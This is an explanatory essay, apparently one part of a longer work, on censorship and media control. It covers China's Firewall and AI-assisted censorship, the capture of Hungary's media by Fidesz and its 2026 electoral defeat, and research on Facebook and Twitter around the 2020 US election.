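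Language models can now do much of this reading. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described an unsecured database of 133,000 Chinese texts, prepared for a language model that would flag sensitive material. One text commented on how power fades by using the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which a keyword filter would probably miss. The model's instructions gave high priority to pollution, financial fraud and labour disputes, which are common causes of protest in China. A censor with this tool could remove complaints before any crowd formed, so the tolerance for criticism that King and colleagues observed may not last. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the system or how widely it was used. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, concluded that Chinese companies had handed much of their censorship to AI but still needed human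 reviewers.

In 2011 a post could circulate for most of a day before somebody deleted it, whereas software can judge a post before anyone else sees it. This speed matters more than the savings on wages, which are probably the least important consequence of automating censorship because the state and the companies could already afford the censors.

The Firewall has also grown. GFW Report, a research group that monitors it, found in 2025 that Henan province had added its own filter, which blocked 4.2 million web domains over about 16 months, more than five times the national Firewall's total. VPNs have also become harder to find. The Open Technology Fund notes that Apple removed them from its App Store in China in 2017. A block like the one on Instagram might therefore lead fewer people to bypass the Firewall today.

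Facial recognition may have strengthened the party more directly than automated censorship. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after protests and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also helped the suppliers develop new products. But the study concerns policing and offers no evidence on whether AI makes control of speech more effective.

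### Why low demand can outlast a perfect block

Sealing the internet completely would give exporters, scientists and Instagram users a common grievance against the government. If the firewall can be bypassed, the most determined people can each use a VPN, and they then have less reason to campaign for everyone else's access. Most other people do not feel that they are missing anything. This approach also takes little effort to maintain, since the government does not have to block every new circumvention tool.

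People may also tolerate censorship because they are used to it. The political scientist Zirui Yang argues that censoring harmless material makes censorship seem normal, according to PoliSciData's summary of Yang's work, *Censoring the Small Stuff*. Someone who has seen censors remove posts about celebrities may not be much bothered when they remove a post about a strike.

Chen and Yang simulated what it would take to undo this. If every student at the universities received a free VPN, the share who could answer the question about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, the share would reach 98%, and it would stay above 90% even after the students had to pay for access. These figures assume that the government would not react, which it surely would. They still show a weakness in the system, which depends on people undervaluing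 uncensored news because they have not tried it. Once they have, their demand for it lasts. The government still needs the Firewall because, without it, foreign newspapers could advertise to Chinese readers and offer them free trials.

A crisis can quickly raise demand for uncensored news. In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in the city of Urumqi, and many Chinese people blamed pandemic restrictions for delaying the victims' escape. Protests broke out in several cities, where some people held up blank sheets of paper. Protesters sent videos past the Firewall to a Chinese artist in Italy, whose Twitter account became a source of news for people inside China. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, though economic damage and a fast-spreading variant had already made them hard to sustain. Police later detained some of the protesters, and the protests never seriously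 threatened the party's hold on power.

Nobody can say whether the Communist Party would fall if the Firewall were removed. The Party had ruled for more than half a century before the Firewall existed. It survived the protests of 1989 by sending in the army, and rapid economic growth won it support. Uncensored news lowered students' trust in the government, but they responded by planning to move abroad, and China holds no national election in which those who stay could vote the Party out.

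## Hungary, 2010–2026: media capture and electoral defeat

Unlike the Chinese Communist Party, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had to stand for election every four years. It won four elections in a row from 2010, each time with two thirds of the seats in parliament, while the government and its allies took over much of the media. On 12 April 2026 it lost by almost 15 percentage points to Tisza, which had become a serious force only two years earlier. International observers found the campaign unfair but the voting orderly. Hungary is therefore the clearest recent test of whether captured media can entrench a government that still lets its opponents run.

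### How Fidesz captured the media

Fidesz began its capture of the media with the regulator. In 2010 parliament created a new media authority by law, the NMHH, and the ruling parties nominated the members of its governing council, according to Euromedia Ownership Monitor's *Hungary* (2025). The authority issued broadcasting licences. Klubrádió, a talk station critical of the government, lost its licence in 2021 and could then broadcast only online.

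The council also appointed the head of MTVA, a body set up in 2011 to run public television, public radio and the state news agency, MTI. MTI's reports were free, so small newspapers that could not afford reporters had a good reason to print the government's version of events.

Private outlets changed hands one at a time. In 2015 Andy Vajna, the government's commissioner for the film industry, acquired the national television channel TV2. The daily *Népszabadság* closed in 2016. Nearly all the staff of Index, then the largest online news site, resigned in 2020 after their editor was dismissed, according to ABC News' *How Hungary's Orbán uses control of the media to escape scrutiny*. Purchases were still continuing in October 2025, when a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, an old friend of Orbán's, bought the tabloid *Blikk*.

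In 2018 the owners of nearly 500 pro-government outlets donated them to a single foundation, KESMA. diplo.news' *Die Wahl in Ungarn und was die Medien damit zu tun haben* describes many of the donors as front men, which would explain why they gave the companies away. The government declared the merger part of a "national strategy", which kept the competition authorities from examining it.

State advertising paid for much of this. In 2021 the prime minister's office was the country's largest advertiser, spending €76 million, followed by the state gambling company at €24 million. By the late 2010s many outlets close to Fidesz earned 75–80% of their advertising revenue from the state. Sources disagree on how one-sided the spending was. Euromedia Ownership Monitor says that about a quarter of it went to independent outlets, while ABC News cites a study that found that up to 90% went to the government's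 allies.

Hungary's media authority paid two advertising agencies 1.5 billion forints (about €4 million) between 2019 and 2026, according to Portfolio's *Az NMHH szerint Balásy Gyula cégei több lapban sem voltak hajlandók hirdetni* (2026). The authority says its staff repeatedly asked the agencies to place advertisements in other outlets, where they would reach more of the intended audience. The agencies usually refused and offered bigger discounts at their preferred outlets. The staff came to regard the popular news site 24.hu and its sister titles as blacklisted. The authority published this account only after Orbán's defeat, when it had a strong incentive to blame others, but the account draws on correspondence from the time.

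### What the advertising bought

All this could have innocent explanations. The state might have advertised in friendly outlets because it wanted to reach their readers, and those outlets might have praised the government because their owners agreed with it. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs, 2021) examined both explanations by looking at what happened when an outlet's owner, or the owner's relationship with the government, changed.

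In a hypothetical example, a newspaper carries ten pages of state advertising and ten pages of private advertising a month. A friend of the prime minister buys it, and the next month it carries thirty pages of state advertising and still ten of private. Its readership cannot have changed that quickly, and private companies evidently don't think it has, so the extra twenty pages are a favour to the new owner.

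In February 2015, Lajos Simicska, a friend of Orbán's since school and the owner of several major outlets, publicly fell out with him. State advertising in his outlets collapsed, and the outlets began to report far more on government corruption. Szeidl and Szucs found large favours in both directions across the outlets they studied. The government gave connected media extra advertising, and those media covered its corruption scandals less.

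It is harder to say how much of the coverage the government bought, because Simicska lost the advertising and stopped being loyal to Orbán at the same time, and either could explain why his newspapers changed. Szeidl and Szucs conclude that money and owners' beliefs both mattered, but their estimate of how much each mattered depends on the assumptions of their economic model. The model also implies that if the state advertises only with its friends, newspapers are worth more to those friends than to anyone else, and the friends will gradually tend to acquire them. In Besley and Prat's terms, advertising gave the government a cheap way to reward an outlet. Szeidl and Szucs measured what newspapers printed but not how their readers voted.

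### How much of the media Fidesz controlled

Pro-government outlets are usually said to make up about 80% of Hungary's media. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint work of six Hungarian organisations, says that they made up over 80% of traditional media. The number may go back to an estimate of 77.8% by Mérték Media Monitor, a Hungarian research group. But that estimate, as Radio Free's *A shrinking space* (2021) reports it, is a share of the money that went to the media in 2017, including the public broadcaster's large budget, so it does not measure the share of outlets or audiences.

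The two sides look much more even when measured by audience, and Euromedia Ownership Monitor calls them "about equal in size". In 2025 the independent channel RTL reached 36% of people each week and TV2 reached 24%. The independent news site Telex reached 28%, and Index, a news site that was pro-government by then, reached 27%.

Media exposure differed between Budapest and the rest of the country, which averages do not show. KESMA published the only daily newspaper in each of the 19 counties and controlled local radio almost everywhere outside Budapest. Someone in the capital could easily watch TV2 and read Telex, but a villager who relied on public radio, the county paper and M1, the main public news channel, heard only the government's side. Fidesz was also strongest in the villages.

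### The campaign

In February 2024 the independent website 444.hu revealed that President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán's, had pardoned a man who helped to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák and Judit Varga, a former justice minister, both resigned. Varga's former husband, Péter Magyar, then gave a long interview about government corruption to Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. The interview drew 2.7 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. Magyar took over the Tisza party, and within about three months it won 30% of the vote in the European Parliament elections.

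State media covered Magyar constantly and with hostility. The OSCE's election-monitoring office, ODIHR, analysed television news from 9 March 2026. On M1, the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of the airtime, mostly neutral or positive in tone, while Tisza received 29%, mostly negative, according to ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). The split was 72% to 26% on TV2 and 80% to 18% on Hír TV, which belonged to KESMA. Only RTL and the smaller channel ATV were broadly balanced. Magyar also had almost no debates in which to respond.

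Magyar went around these channels by touring the country and using Facebook, where 43% of Hungarians get news, to bring people to his rallies. Between mid-January and mid-March, his 50 most popular posts received 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, while Orbán's received 2.8 million, according to Political Capital, a think tank in Budapest. In the last week, Fidesz politicians posted two and a half times as much as Tisza's but received about 3.5 million fewer reactions. These counts are a better measure of enthusiasm than of votes, since one keen supporter can react to every post.

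Google and Meta had also removed one of Fidesz's main advantages. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on political advertising on the two companies' platforms, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. Much of this kind of advertising promoted a network of pro-government influencers called Megafon, whose videos, according to Transitions' *Diminishing Returns on Media Capture*, were meant less to persuade people than to saturate their feeds. That autumn both companies stopped carrying political advertisements anywhere in the European Union, saying that a new EU transparency law made them too difficult to handle. Most of the paid campaign disappeared, but some advertisements still got through. In January 2026, fourteen Fidesz candidates ran 181 advertisements on Facebook, which classed only 19 of them as political and removed them.

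Fidesz and its allies instead made heavy use of AI-generated video. One clip showed Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, telephoning Magyar. The most notorious showed a small girl waiting for her father to come home from a war, and soldiers capturing and executing him. It had about 1.5 million views across two Fidesz Facebook pages. The message was that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine.

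In a Political Capital survey, 73% of social media users said they had seen manipulative AI content about politics, and 90% of respondents called its use in politics unacceptable. Political Capital takes this as a sign that the videos failed, but people can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it. Two polls by another institute, Policy Solutions, are better evidence. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, while the videos were circulating.

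### The result

The votes in the final count below are from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), and the division of seats is from XpatLoop's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary* (2026). Fidesz ran with a small Christian Democratic ally, and Our Homeland is a radical-right party.

| Party | List votes | Share | Constituency seats | List seats | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
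| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Our Homeland | 358,372 | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Some accounts give Tisza 55.8% and Fidesz 36.3%, counting only votes cast in Hungary. Those figures exclude postal ballots from citizens without a Hungarian address, 84% of which went to Fidesz. Turnout was 79.6%, up from 70.2% in 2022 and the highest since the first free election in 1990, according to KSH's *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026). Orbán conceded within hours.

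Tisza won 71% of the seats with 53% of the vote in 2026 because the electoral rules favor the largest party. Hungary elects 106 of its 199 members of parliament in single-member constituencies and then gives the largest party a further bonus. Fidesz designed these rules and had benefited from them in three earlier elections.

### Why the propaganda stopped working

In *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, Teczár (2026) put that question to Ágnes Urbán of Mérték and Péter Krekó of Political Capital. Both had studied the system for years, but they disagreed about the economy.

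Urbán had begun to change her mind before the vote, after hearing an argument that economic data predict Hungarian elections and that propaganda makes little difference. The prediction proved correct. Hungary had gone through stagnation, very high inflation and a decline in public services. In *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe, Hispán (2026) also attributes much of Fidesz's weakening to these problems. Guriev and Treisman's theory of informational autocracy would predict this effect.

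Krekó is warier of economic explanations, because he has seen propaganda override experience. In 2022, he says, more than half of voters believed that an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front. Fidesz won that election easily. In 2026 it ran much the same campaign, but 62% of Hungarians rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw the country into the war. Krekó thinks the pardon scandal made the difference, because a party that had campaigned on protecting children could no longer moralise.

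The scandal, the new challenger and the worst of the inflation all came between the 2022 and 2026 elections. Any of them could explain the change, and two elections are not enough to separate their effects.

Magyar himself probably mattered as much as anything he said. For years even voters who disliked Orbán had expected him to win, so they had little reason to support the opposition. By June 2025, 53% of people considered Magyar competent to be prime minister, against 44% for Orbán, and slightly more expected Tisza to win than Fidesz, according to a poll by the Medián institute. Several older opposition parties then withdrew their national lists to avoid splitting the vote. Magyar had also spent years close to the government and knew how its communications team worked. He often warned his followers of the next smear, so they were ready for it. Journalists gave similar advance warnings about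 Russian influence operations. They also published leaked calls in which Orbán's foreign minister appeared to be helping Moscow, which badly damaged Fidesz because it had made national sovereignty its main theme.

Urbán's other explanation is that the propaganda angered some people, especially the young, into political activity. She says researchers paid too little attention to them and too much to those who believed it. The rise in turnout fits this explanation, as does an earlier experiment in which volunteers delivered independent newsletters door to door to get around captured media. Drucker and Gáspár (2025), in *Print It Yourself!*, found that the newsletters slightly raised turnout and the opposition's vote but took no support away from the ruling party.

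Mobilisation cannot fully explain the result, though. Fidesz won about 3.06 million list votes in 2022 and some 600,000 fewer in 2026, even though far more people voted. According to Political Capital, the propaganda still mobilised loyal supporters but no longer persuaded anyone else. This overstates the propaganda's effect, since many of those loyal supporters must have stopped voting for Fidesz too.

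The most surprising of these explanations is that Fidesz fooled itself. Pollsters close to the government kept reporting a Fidesz lead until the vote, and much of the leadership seems to have believed them. "We deceived ourselves", one Fidesz politician said afterwards. A ruler who controls the news has fewer ways of finding out that he is in trouble. Political Capital treats this self-deception as a reason for the poor campaign. It may also help explain why the campaign was free enough for Fidesz to lose. Russia's government has kept serious challengers off the ballot, and a Hungarian government that knew it was 15 points behind might have been tempted to try the same. That would have been harder inside the European Union, and there is no evidence that Orbán considered it.

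### What capture had done for Fidesz before

Captured media may have helped Fidesz win earlier elections even though the party lost in 2026. Benedek argued in *Transforming the Political Public Sphere* (2024), published while Fidesz was still winning, that the party's dominance of public debate played "a crucial role in securing electoral victories". Nobody has measured that role the way Enikolopov and colleagues measured the effect of NTV in Russia, so its size is a matter of judgement.

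In 2022 Fidesz finished about 20 points ahead of the united opposition. Fair coverage would have had to move about one voter in ten from Fidesz to the opposition to erase that lead, which is possible but would be a large effect. In 2014 and 2018, by contrast, Fidesz won 133 seats, exactly the number it needed for a two-thirds majority. Losing a single constituency in either election would have cost it the power to change the constitution on its own, and a very small media effect could have decided one constituency.

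Those majorities made Fidesz so hard to dislodge. With two thirds of parliament, it could redraw constituencies, write laws that only another two-thirds majority could repeal, and fill the constitutional court, the prosecution service and the media council with its own people. Some appointees had terms that would outlast the government. The elected members of the national election commission, for example, can stay until September 2031. Tisza won 141 seats, eight more than it needed for two thirds. If it had won by only two or three points, it would have formed a government but would probably have had to keep Orbán's media council and much of the media law.

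An ordinary election removed Fidesz, so the media system did not entrench the party in the strict sense. The media system very likely enlarged some of Fidesz's victories, and those victories came close to protecting the system from a change of government. It is impossible to say whether it also delayed Fidesz's defeat by one or more elections, because the opposition was divided and unconvincing until Magyar appeared and might have lost anyway.

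### After the defeat

Part of the system collapsed before anyone passed a law. CJR's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* (2026) reports that TV2 dismissed its news director and took its two best-known presenters off the air, and that journalists at MTI rebelled against their director and demanded impartiality. TV2's speed suggests that its loyalty depended heavily on who controlled the state's money. Three days after the election, Magyar visited MTVA, told his interviewers that their "factory of lies" would shut down, and left to applause from the staff.

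On 23 June parliament voted 145 to 39 to replace MTVA, according to Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria*. The law created one company for public radio and television, MRTV, and another for the news agency. An independent nine-member council owns both and chooses their directors. The governing party nominates three council members, the opposition three and professional media organisations three, so the government's nominees need at least two other votes to pass a decision. Nobody who has held party office in the past five years may serve on the council.

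The law also dismissed the heads of public media, whose terms ended on 27 June, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026). Avaz's *Nova vlast u Mađarskoj najavila promjene u javnim medijima* reported that the bill put the culture minister, Zoltán Tarr, in charge until the council could choose their successors. This exposed the new government to the charge that it, too, was intervening in public media. The charge has some force, because the reform was supposed to prevent a minister from controlling the public broadcaster. The alternative was to leave Orbán's appointees in place for months or years, and it is hard to see how they could have run an impartial service.

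The interim lasted about five months. MRTV came into being on 21 October, and a month later the council voted six to one for Attila Kert, former head of Euronews's Hungarian service, to lead it, according to TASR's *Novým šéfom verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku je Attila Kert* (2026). Kert has said he may cut a quarter of the staff. He had also given his opinion on the law while it was being drafted. According to Székelyhon's *Megválasztották a magyar közmédia új vezérigazgatóját, aki 25 százalékos elbocsátást helyezett kilátásba* (2026), he said he had no contract with anyone and was not paid for the advice.

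A more lasting worry is that Tisza has enough seats to rewrite this law whenever it likes, as Fidesz did in 2010. Some journalists are also uneasy that Magyar, at his first press conference after the election, thanked Balázs Kaufmann, the 444.hu reporter who had broken the pardon story. Kaufmann told CJR that he first thought the new leader was trying to tame the press, but later decided it had only been a kind gesture.

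The private half of the system is breaking up more slowly. In November Mészáros agreed to sell Atmedia, which sells advertising time for the public broadcaster, TV2 and Hír TV. Atmedia took in more than 57 billion forints (about €150 million) in 2025. The buyer is keeping the same managers, and Világgazdaság's *Gazdát cserél Mészáros Lőrinc 57 milliárdos cége, az Atmedia* (2026) does not give a price. Magyar has promised to halt state advertising and reorganise it. Gábor Polyák, a professor of media law in Budapest, told CJR in April that KESMA was on "death row" and that only about half a dozen right-wing outlets could survive in a competitive market.

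If Polyák is right, many county newspapers, the only dailies in their counties, will close, and people there will depend even more on Facebook. Polyák expects the next local elections, three years away, to show whether the new public broadcaster can resist political pressure.

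## Facebook, Instagram and Twitter around the 2020 US election

Hungary's government used media companies against its opponents, but in the United States private companies used their own power against a sitting president. In October 2020, Facebook and Twitter limited the spread of a newspaper story that might have helped Donald Trump, and in January 2021 they removed him from their platforms. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, also let academics experiment on the feeds of tens of thousands of users during the campaign. Those experiments provide unusually direct measurements of how much a platform can change political opinion by changing what people see.

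### The turnout message of 2010

On 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, Facebook showed a reminder to vote to almost every adult American who logged in. About 98% of them saw a "social message" at the top of their feed, according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, and the company held back small groups for comparison. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) found that the messages affected whether people voted as well as what they wrote online. They used public records to check who had voted among about 6 million of the users.

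The message had an effect of less than half a percentage point on each person. But it reached so many people that it led about 60,000 of them to vote, and another 280,000 voted because a close friend had seen it, according to *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017).

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, and their arithmetic shows how a tiny effect scales. They matched 14.5 million users who were due to get the message to voting records from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, which implies some 36 million such users nationwide. The message raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, and each user had about five close friends, who each became 0.1 points more likely to vote:

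direct votes = 36 million × 0.0024 ≈ 90,000

votes through friends = 36 million × 5 × 0.001 ≈ 180,000

The total of 270,000 is uncertain because the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.44 points, or about 11,000 to 160,000 votes.

A reminder that goes to everyone helps both parties, but a company could send it only to people whose politics it liked. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. By the 2012 estimates, a reminder to 1.6 million Biden supporters there would have produced about 11,800 extra votes, if their close friends also supported him. There is no evidence that Facebook has done this. Selective reminders could change the result only in a very close race, and the company would have to repeat them at every election.

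### Experiments on the 2020 campaign

In 2020 Meta and a group of academics tested several changes to what users saw, mostly from 24 September to 23 December. Meta did not pay the academics for the work and could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the text of the papers. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

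*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) switched off the ranking algorithm and showed the newest posts first. A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) removed sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) paid people to stay off both platforms completely.

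| Change | Participants | Effect on what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | On Facebook, over two thirds more from untrustworthy sources and almost half as much uncivil content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, reliable or not | None detected, but participants knew less about the news |
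| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded posts fell from 54% of the feed to 36% | None detected |
| No repeat sources of misinformation | Nearly 16,000 across both | About 70% less from these sources | None detected |
| Account switched off | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | No feed for most of the six weeks before the election | No clear effect on polarisation or trust in the election |

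The samples were large enough for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out a change of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of their eight main measures, which included hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

The data also suggest why the experiment had so little effect. A typical participant saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The experiment cut this to 92 out of 255, but most of the replacement posts came from sources with no strong leaning, and people reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. David Lazer, who worked on the project, told Fortune (2023) that the algorithms make it "easier for people to do what they're inclined to do".

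In a more drastic test, Allcott and colleagues offered one group $150 to give up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and a comparison group $25 to give it up for one week. Over the five weeks before the election, the first group used the platform about 83% less than the second. People without Facebook posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions, but were about as likely to vote. They also knew less about recent events. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* confirmed this result during the 2022 French presidential election.

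Leaving Facebook seemed to lower Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by 1.16 percentage points, so access to Facebook may have helped Trump, whose supporters often accused the company of favouring Biden. The result narrowly missed the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Participants' opinions of Trump also barely moved, and the change in those opinions would predict a shift in votes less than a third as large. If the effect is real, it is far smaller than the 8.9 points by which the channel NTV reduced the vote share of Russia's government party in 1999, but Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than a point each.

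All these experiments were short, and the participants had used the platforms for years. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, which reports a later experiment on X, notes that the algorithm might have shaped people's views before anyone switched it off. The studies also changed the feeds of only a tiny share of Facebook's American users and left the rest of the country as it was. Like the comparisons of radio signals in Germany, they miss anything that affects everyone equally, such as politicians learning to write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them.

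Feeds can have some effect on attitudes within days. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used software that rearranged the feeds of 1,256 X users as the posts arrived, so they did not need the platform's permission. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the software identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes with a language model and moved them up or down. Participants' feelings towards the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. This experiment targeted the most hostile posts, while Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including posts unrelated to politics.

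### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

Facebook was also changing its feed for everyone while the academics were studying it. Around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures to slow the spread of inflammatory and false posts. Most of them are still secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson had helped to write. One measure cut a post's distribution by 60% if software judged it 60% likely to be hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts containing phrases about voter fraud. Facebook dropped this measure on 30 November, brought it back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and ended it again that month.

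In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that these measures had distorted the comparison between the algorithm and the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithm showed people 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, which made it seem to protect against misinformation. In a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views had dropped by about 24% after election day. Readers might therefore have credited the ordinary algorithm with an effect of the emergency one.

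Combining the two figures gives a rough correction. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. Without the 24% cut from the measures, it would have contained about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). That is still fewer than in the chronological feed, but the gap is about half as large. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment, or larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden some of their effect.

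Guess and colleagues stood by their results. According to Jackson, they pointed out that they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results, but they had not mentioned that the ranking system changed halfway through, which was the critics' main complaint.

The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the emergency measures probably widened the difference between the two feeds and people's opinions still did not diverge. The measures are a bigger problem for the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, which removed misinformation from feeds that Facebook had already cleaned. It took out only about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

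The dispute also shows how much control the company had over exposure. Another study from the project, which Iyer summarises, found that views of the most widely reshared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election. Facebook could have kept such measures but dropped most of them. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, told Courthouse News that companies may have no financial incentive to reduce misinformation. Jackson reports that Facebook abandoned some changes to groups after an internal study found they slowed the groups' growth too much.

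### The Hunter Biden laptop story

On 14 October 2020 the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Biden's son Hunter had apparently left at a repair shop in Delaware. It presented them as evidence that Hunter had introduced his father to an executive of a Ukrainian company that was paying Hunter. Twitter blocked the link, even in private messages, under its rule against hacked material, and locked the newspaper's account. Facebook allowed the link but demoted it until fact-checkers could assess the story. Both companies feared a repeat of 2016, when Russian hackers leaked Democratic emails. Federal officials had warned them to expect a similar leak.

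Within two days, Twitter lifted its block on links to the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop, but the newspaper's account stayed locked for about two weeks. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter at the time, said on 16 October 2020 that blocking the links had been wrong. Other newspapers later authenticated many of the emails from the laptop, and prosecutors used it as evidence in Hunter Biden's 2024 trial on gun charges. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that Facebook should not have demoted the story.

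The restrictions did not keep the story from the public. Fox News covered it heavily, Trump raised it in the final televised debate, and the block itself drew news coverage. Facebook had demoted the story, which was largely authentic, but its users still picked up an exaggerated version. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which was running at the time, people who had left the platform were less likely to believe the false claim that the laptop proved Joe Biden had taken bribes from foreign powers.

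Nobody has measured whether the restrictions changed any votes, but the election was close. If about 22,000 Biden voters spread in the right proportions across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had chosen Trump, the electoral college would have been tied, and the House of Representatives would probably have elected him. Some conservatives cite surveys in which Biden voters said they would have voted differently had they known about the laptop, but people are poor judges of what they would have done, and the surveys included people who had missed the story for other reasons, such as a lack of interest. The restrictions could have decided the election, but that seems unlikely, because the story circulated widely and much larger changes to people's feeds had little effect on their opinions.

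### The removals of January 2021

Trump refused to accept defeat, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. Facebook and Instagram suspended him the next day. On 8 January Twitter banned him permanently. It also removed about 70,000 other accounts, many of which promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory.

Misinformation on Twitter then declined. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users. The number of panel members sharing QAnon material fell from about 650 before the removals to about 200 two weeks after them. Users who had followed the banned accounts but were not banned themselves also shared less misinformation afterwards.

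The effect of the bans is difficult to separate from that of other events that fortnight. The riot may have embarrassed some people into silence, and claims about overturning the election lost much of their purpose once Biden took office. The decline was also partly temporary for at least one topic, vaccines. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2025 study, found that vaccine posts from a community of right-wing leaders, which had included Trump, dropped sharply after the removals and later partly recovered.

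Banned users could also go elsewhere. Many conservatives had already joined Parler, a smaller network with looser rules. Then Apple and Google withdrew its app and Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline for about a month. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) reviews the research on such moves and finds it inconsistent. Some bans, such as Reddit's closure of racist communities, reduced abuse. But a study of Parler's users found that they moved to other fringe sites, and *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) raised the possibility that the bans had exposed some people to more extreme material.

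Buntain and Snegovaya tracked 1,778 Twitter accounts whose owners had described their politics in a survey, and judged each account's leaning from the news sites it linked to. Right after the removals, people on both sides shared more partisan sources, a shift about as large as moving from the *Washington Post* to the left-wing *HuffPost*. Over the following year they moved back towards the centre. Similar accounts on Reddit showed neither change, so the cause was probably specific to Twitter. But conservatives were more likely than others to have stopped using Twitter by April 2022, which makes the calmer conversation that remained less of an achievement.

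The bans reduced Trump's reach far more than his political support. In polls over the following years, most Republicans continued to doubt Biden's victory, and Trump remained the party's dominant figure. He could still reach them through rallies, friendly television channels and, from 2022, his own social network, Truth Social.

### Restored accounts and the end of fact-checking

Twitter's ban on Trump lasted 22 months. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and restored Trump's account in November, after polling users. Meta restored his accounts in early 2023, after deciding that the risk to public safety had receded. Trump won the presidential election of November 2024 by about 1.5 percentage points. In 2025 Meta, X and YouTube paid about $60 million in total to settle his lawsuits over the suspensions.

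On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, saying they were too politically biased. Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. The US fact-checking program ended in April. Its replacement, Community Notes, copies X's system, in which volunteers write corrections. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

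Fact-checkers published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, but software matched their verdicts to copies of the same claims and labelled about 180 million pieces of content that year, according to UTS. A source that fact-checkers caught twice counted as untrustworthy, and Facebook could then demote everything it posted. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues used the list of these sources in their experiment. UTS quotes their warning that their intervention "is no longer possible" in the United States and that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably.

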